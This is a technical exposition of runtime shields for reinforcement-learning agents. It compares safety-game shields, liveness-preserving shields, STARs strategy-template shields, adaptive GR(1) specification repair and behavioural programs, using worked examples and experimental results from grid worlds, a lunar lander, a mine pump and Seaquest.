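One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. The monitor alone would detect an overflow only when it happened, but solving the game identifies the last moment when the agent can still prevent it. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

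A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it isn't permitted. In both cases, the shield and the environment together form a product MDP. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore still converges, as long as the learner can observe the shield's state.

### A deadline monitor in the game

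A deadline monitor is already a specification automaton, so it fits into the game unchanged. Each game state then includes a timer reading. In one test by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot in a grid world may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, which is in effect a deadline for leaving it. The shield that enforces this rule and prevents collisions took 2 seconds to compute, and only the unshielded robots received penalties for violations.

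Suppose SERVE in the request example could never fail more than twice in a row. With a deadline of ten steps, the shield would permit WORK for seven steps and then only SERVE. Under a post-posed shield, an agent that can't see the timer and always proposes WORK would still meet the deadline, because the shield tracks the time and replaces WORK with SERVE after the seventh step.

In the actual example, the abstraction must allow any number of failures in a row. The environment, treated as an opponent as in the other games, can then make every SERVE fail, so the algorithm finds no winning strategy for any deadline. However, an agent that always chose SERVE would almost never miss a ten-step deadline.

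Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, but only relative to the abstraction. For every action it blocks, some environment consistent with the abstraction and the run so far could cause a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. That violation may be extremely unlikely in the real environment, but the shield cannot account for this.

A designer can still get a shield by assuming that SERVE never fails three times in a row. With this shield, an agent that always proposes WORK behaves exactly like the best policy for a permitted miss probability of 0.001. The assumption is false in one run in a thousand, and those runs miss the deadline, so the risk is still there as part of the model. If the designer knows the probabilities, a shield with a risk budget can handle the same risk explicitly.

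### Why a list of permitted actions can't enforce an event

Without a deadline, a fixed list of permitted actions for each state either allows endless WORK or rules out harmless delays. A shield that tracks the whole run also allows endless WORK if it blocks only actions that would make D unreachable. The run can still reach D after one more WORK, no matter how many came before, so the shield always permits another.

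*Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) also concludes that a shield deviating as little as possible from the system's choices would postpone enforcing a liveness property for as long as it could, and in practice would never enforce the property.

A shield that makes the agent serve therefore has to override a WORK action that was still harmless. If the shield follows fixed rules, it must override the agent after some number N of consecutive WORK proposals. N is a deadline for trying to reach D. Unlike a deadline for reaching D, it can hold with certainty, as Katz's rule against repeated outputs does. The requirement doesn't determine N, so the designer can make it as large as they like and choose a different N for every request.

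### Preserving liveness that the system already has

Könighofer and colleagues extend their shields so that correcting a safety violation doesn't make the system violate a liveness property it would otherwise satisfy, but they don't try to enforce liveness itself.

The extension applies to two kinds of shield. A k-stabilising shield deviates from the system's outputs for at most k consecutive steps after an error. No such k exists for many systems, so an admissible shield instead returns control as soon as it can if the system cooperates.

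Their traffic light example shows how a shield can enforce safety but break liveness. Two roads cross, and the two lights must never be green at the same time. The green light also can't pass from one road to the other without a step in which both are red. Suppose a faulty controller makes both lights green at every step. This violates safety but satisfies the liveness property that nobody waits forever, because each road gets a green light infinitely often. A shield that always turned the second light red would be safe, but drivers on the second road would never move. To preserve liveness, the shield has to let the roads take turns.

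The guarantee depends on the system's own behaviour. If the controller kept the second road red forever, it would violate no safety property, so the shield would not intervene. For the same reason, such a shield doesn't stop an agent that always chooses WORK.

### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce liveness itself. Their shields, called STARs, work on a policy that has already finished training and assigns a probability to each action. They cover every omega-regular property. Each shield is based on a strategy template, which describes many successful policies at once by sorting actions into three categories:

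- **Unsafe** actions, which the agent must never take.
- **Co-live** actions, which it may take only finitely often.
- **Live groups**, which are sets of actions that make progress. If a run visits the states where a group's actions are available infinitely often, it must also take actions from the group infinitely often.

Co-live actions matter for requirements such as FG goal, where they include the actions that leave the goal. In the request example with RUSH, RUSH is unsafe and SERVE forms a live group by itself. This live group allows any finite number of WORKs and excludes only endless WORK. A list of permitted actions can't express this condition, but the condition is itself a liveness property, so the shield needs a way to enforce it step by step.

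It does this with counters. One counter for each live group records how often the run has visited the group's states since the agent last took one of its actions. Another records how often the agent has taken each co-live action. At each step, the shield changes the policy's probabilities as follows:

1. Set the probability of every unsafe action to 0.
2. Add γ times the group's counter to each action in a live group, and subtract γ times the action's counter from each co-live action.
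3. Replace negative values with 0 and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. Set every probability of at most θ to 0 and rescale again.

The enforcement parameter γ controls how quickly the shield increases its pressure on the agent. The small positive threshold θ makes the shield eventually remove the alternatives altogether.

Take the request example without RUSH and a policy that chooses WORK with probability 0.99 and SERVE with probability 0.01. After n WORKs in a row, and before the threshold applies, the shielded agent chooses SERVE with probability

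$$\frac{0.01+\gamma n}{1+\gamma n}$$

With θ = 0.005, the shield has these effects:

| γ | Average number of steps up to the first SERVE | Longest possible run of WORK |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 100 | unlimited |
| 0.01 | 13 | 19,700 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 1,970 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 197 |

The last column gives the number N, which the requirement doesn't specify. N is far larger than the average wait because θ removes WORK only when its probability is already tiny. In a longer version of the paper, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) show that a live group's counter can't exceed the larger of (1/θ − 1)/γ and 1.

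The counter for SERVE resets to 0 when the agent chooses SERVE, even if the attempt fails, so the shield limits the time between attempts but not the time until D. That limit is enough for the agent to reach D with probability 1, since each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9.

The designer can compute the template in two ways. In the "sure" version, random outcomes are treated as an opponent's choices, so, as in the safety game, the request example has no solution. The "almost sure" version keeps the outcomes random and requires success only with probability 1. Both versions require knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

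### How much a template shield interferes

STARs can't intervene only when necessary, so Anand and colleagues prove a different limit on their interference. For any length l and any ε above 0, there are values of γ and θ for which the shield lowers the probability of each l-step history by less than ε, if that history could still lead to success. A shield with a small γ barely changes the start of a run and takes effect only after a long delay.

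If the agent can satisfy the requirement from every state, the discounted reward can therefore also stay within ε of the original policy's reward. In the request example, the reward stays close to the unshielded policy's, while each WORK still increases the pressure to choose SERVE. This doesn't produce a best policy, because a smaller γ can always postpone SERVE further.

Average reward is harder to preserve because late steps count as much as early ones. The proof requires an environment in which the agent can keep moving between rewarding states and the states that satisfy the requirement. But Anand and colleagues point out that in such an environment, a policy that gives every action a positive probability already satisfies the requirement almost surely. The shield then makes the agent more often reach the required states, which it might otherwise reach extremely rarely.

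The designer can change γ during a run, for example to send a robot to its charging station when the battery is low. For discounted rewards, Anand and colleagues suggest starting with a low γ and raising it later, when discounting has made rewards small. This is a gradual version of Zeitler and colleagues' construction, in which the agent collects reward for k steps and then switches to the liveness requirement. The designer can also add requirements or mark a broken action as unavailable without retraining the policy, but the guarantee holds only if the agent can still satisfy all the requirements together from its current state.

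### Tests of STARs

The first test used 383 random grid worlds, from 5 to 13 squares wide. The robot's policy maximised average reward and ignored a target region, so the shield had to make the robot keep returning there. The region was far from the rewards in 189 grids and close to them in 194. Anand and colleagues ran each robot for 100,000 steps. A higher γ led to more frequent visits and less reward, and the effect was stronger when the target was far from the rewards.

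They compared STARs with a baseline that simply made the policy more random. At similar levels of reward, the robots with STARs visited the target region much more often. The baseline could not raise the visit frequency above a very low level because the extra randomness sent the robot all over the grid. They did not directly compare STARs with the most similar earlier liveness shield because its software wasn't publicly available.

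A second test measured how long it took to compute the shield in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook together and the shield makes them keep producing soups that follow certain recipes. The environments had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. The computation took about an hour for the larger ones, but it only has to run once, before deployment.

In the third test, a lunar lander, the shield had no formal guarantee. The lander's state has eight continuous dimensions, but the shield used a 60 × 60 grid of positions and crudely assumed that each action moves the lander by one square. The original policy could land safely but ignored the landing pad, which appeared in a random place. The results below come from 200 simulated landings.

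| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield was meant to stop the lander from leaving the area or touching down outside the pad, but it did not steer the lander towards the pad. STARs did, and successful landings were also faster with them. The 87 per cent is for a well-chosen γ, so a designer who hasn't tuned γ for the task could get a lower figure.

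### Repairing the assumptions during a run

All of these shields rely on a model that the designer writes in advance. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that changes its model when the environment behaves in a way the model rules out.

The requirements are written in GR(1), a part of linear temporal logic in which every specification has the form "if the environment keeps these assumptions, the system keeps these guarantees". Each side can include starting conditions, rules about consecutive steps, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. A response property G(p → F q) can be expressed with a `pending` bit, because the property holds exactly when the bit is false infinitely often. Solving the game for a GR(1) specification takes polynomial time, versus doubly exponential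 time for general linear temporal logic, so the shield can be recomputed during a run.

The shield permits every action that keeps the game in a region from which the system can still satisfy all its guarantees, so the agent never enters a state where liveness has become impossible. But Georgescu and colleagues state that the shield doesn't enforce liveness. In the request example, it would block RUSH but let the agent choose WORK forever.

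When an observation violates an assumption, the repair works as follows:

1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still keep its guarantees under the weaker assumptions.
3. If not, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment could break the guarantees, and the learning program uses it to weaken them. This may take several rounds.
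4. The tool computes a new shield from the repaired specification.

The new shield always permits some action from the current state, so the run can continue. But it may do this by enforcing only part of the original requirement.

The main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after high water and must be off after methane appears, because a spark could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict, so the repair applies the high-water rule only when there is no methane.

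Georgescu and colleagues also consider the liveness property that high water always eventually goes down. No controller can guarantee this against an opponent, because methane might stay forever and keep the pump off. They therefore assume that two consecutive steps without methane occur infinitely often. In their simulation, methane disappears with probability 0.25 at each step and then stays away for another step with probability 5/6, so the assumption holds almost surely. It must still be stated separately because the game doesn't use these probabilities.

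### Rewards and compliance under repair

In the mine test, the agent trained for 200,000 steps in an environment where the original assumption held, then was evaluated in one where it did not. In the second test, which used Seaquest, the agent trained for up to 10 million steps. The submarine's oxygen fell by one unit per step during training, but during evaluation it fell by two units per step once the oxygen level reached 48. DQN, like PPO, is a standard learning algorithm. The figures are averages over ten seeds for the mine and five for Seaquest, with 20 evaluation episodes each.

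| Task | Method | Evaluation reward | Episodes that met the safety guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Mine | DQN with a static shield | −747 | 0% |
| Mine | DQN with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Mine | Fixed controller for the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Seaquest | PPO without a shield | 0 | 0% |
| Seaquest | PPO with a static shield | 0 | 0% |
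| Seaquest | PPO with the adaptive shield | 59 | 100% |
| Seaquest | PPO with a shield repaired in advance | 76 | 100% |

In the mine, the fully compliant agent did only about 2 per cent worse than the agent with the static shield, which let the agent's action through whenever its two rules conflicted. The fixed controller also complied, but its reward was much lower because it follows one strategy and can't pump early when electricity is cheap. In Seaquest, the difference between the two successful shields is smaller than the uncertainty in the results. With these shields, the agents earned far less than the 225 and 262 they had earned in training, so repairing the shield kept the submarine safe but didn't restore its performance.

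The compliance figures cover only the safety guarantees. For Seaquest, they count episodes in which the submarine never ran out of oxygen. The specification also contains a response property, which requires the submarine to reach the depth of every diver who appears. The repair dropped this requirement for depths that the submarine could no longer visit safely, and the results don't show how often the submarine reached the remaining depths.

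The change also happened to come early enough for the submarine to surface. According to the specification, the submarine rises 4 units per step and the greatest depth is 92, so surfacing takes at most 23 steps. At the faster rate, this uses at most 46 units of oxygen, and the submarine had 48 left when the rate changed. The original shield would have allowed the submarine to be at the bottom with only 24 units left. If the oxygen had started to fall faster then, no shield could have brought the submarine up in time, and the repair would have had to weaken the oxygen rule itself.

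### Liveness in behavioural programs

With behavioural programming, developers can write such requirements directly into software. A behavioural program consists of independent modules, each of which usually expresses one requirement. At every step, each module can request, wait for or block events, and the program selects an event that some module requests and none blocks. Katz's override rules for neural networks use the same approach. Blocking is enough to enforce a safety property but not a liveness property, because liveness doesn't require any single event to be blocked.

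*Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* (Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss, 2024) lets a module mark some of its states as "must-finish". In the request example, a module would enter such a state when a request arrives and leave it when the request is done. A run violates the requirement if and only if it stays there forever.

They propose two ways to execute these programs. One translates the program into a Büchi automaton, which can distinguish runs that finish their tasks from runs that leave a task open forever. The other treats event selection as an MDP and turns the marks into rewards, so that reinforcement learning can learn which events to select. The automaton represents the program exactly, but it grows with the number of combinations of module states. Deep reinforcement learning could handle larger programs, but the reliability of the learned policy depends on how well it was trained.

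### When the model is wrong

The designs differ in what they do about an event without a deadline and in what they need to know:

| Design | Effect on an event with no deadline | Required knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-game shield | none, unless the designer adds a deadline | every possible response of the environment |
| Liveness-preserving shield | keeps it if the system already ensures it | the system's liveness property |
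| STARs | makes it happen | which transitions are possible |
| Adaptive GR(1) shield | keeps it possible | assumptions, which it can weaken later |
| Behavioural program with an automaton | excludes runs that never finish | all modules and the events they respond to |

If the environment does something outside the abstraction, the safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues moves to a state that counts as a win for the agent. This convention is necessary to compute the shield, since no strategy can cover behaviour that the abstraction excludes. But the shield guarantees nothing after such an event.

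For liveness, as with the winning region of an MDP, the model can also fail by including a transition that doesn't exist. If SERVE were broken and never led to D, STARs would keep raising the probability of SERVE, and the agent would keep trying it without ever finishing the request. Anand and colleagues note that a model for an unknown environment would have to include too many transitions for safety and too few for liveness, and they leave this to future work.

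The adaptive shield can detect a false assumption about consecutive steps, because a single observation can disprove it, but no finite run can disprove a liveness assumption such as the one about methane, so the shield can't detect when one is false. Georgescu and colleagues therefore suggest a warning, but no automatic repair, after many steps without a methane-free interval. If methane clears with probability 0.25 at each step, a warning after 20 steps would be a false alarm in about 0.3 per cent of methane episodes. As with any deadline, the designer has to choose the number of steps by weighing false alarms against the harm of noticing a real failure late.
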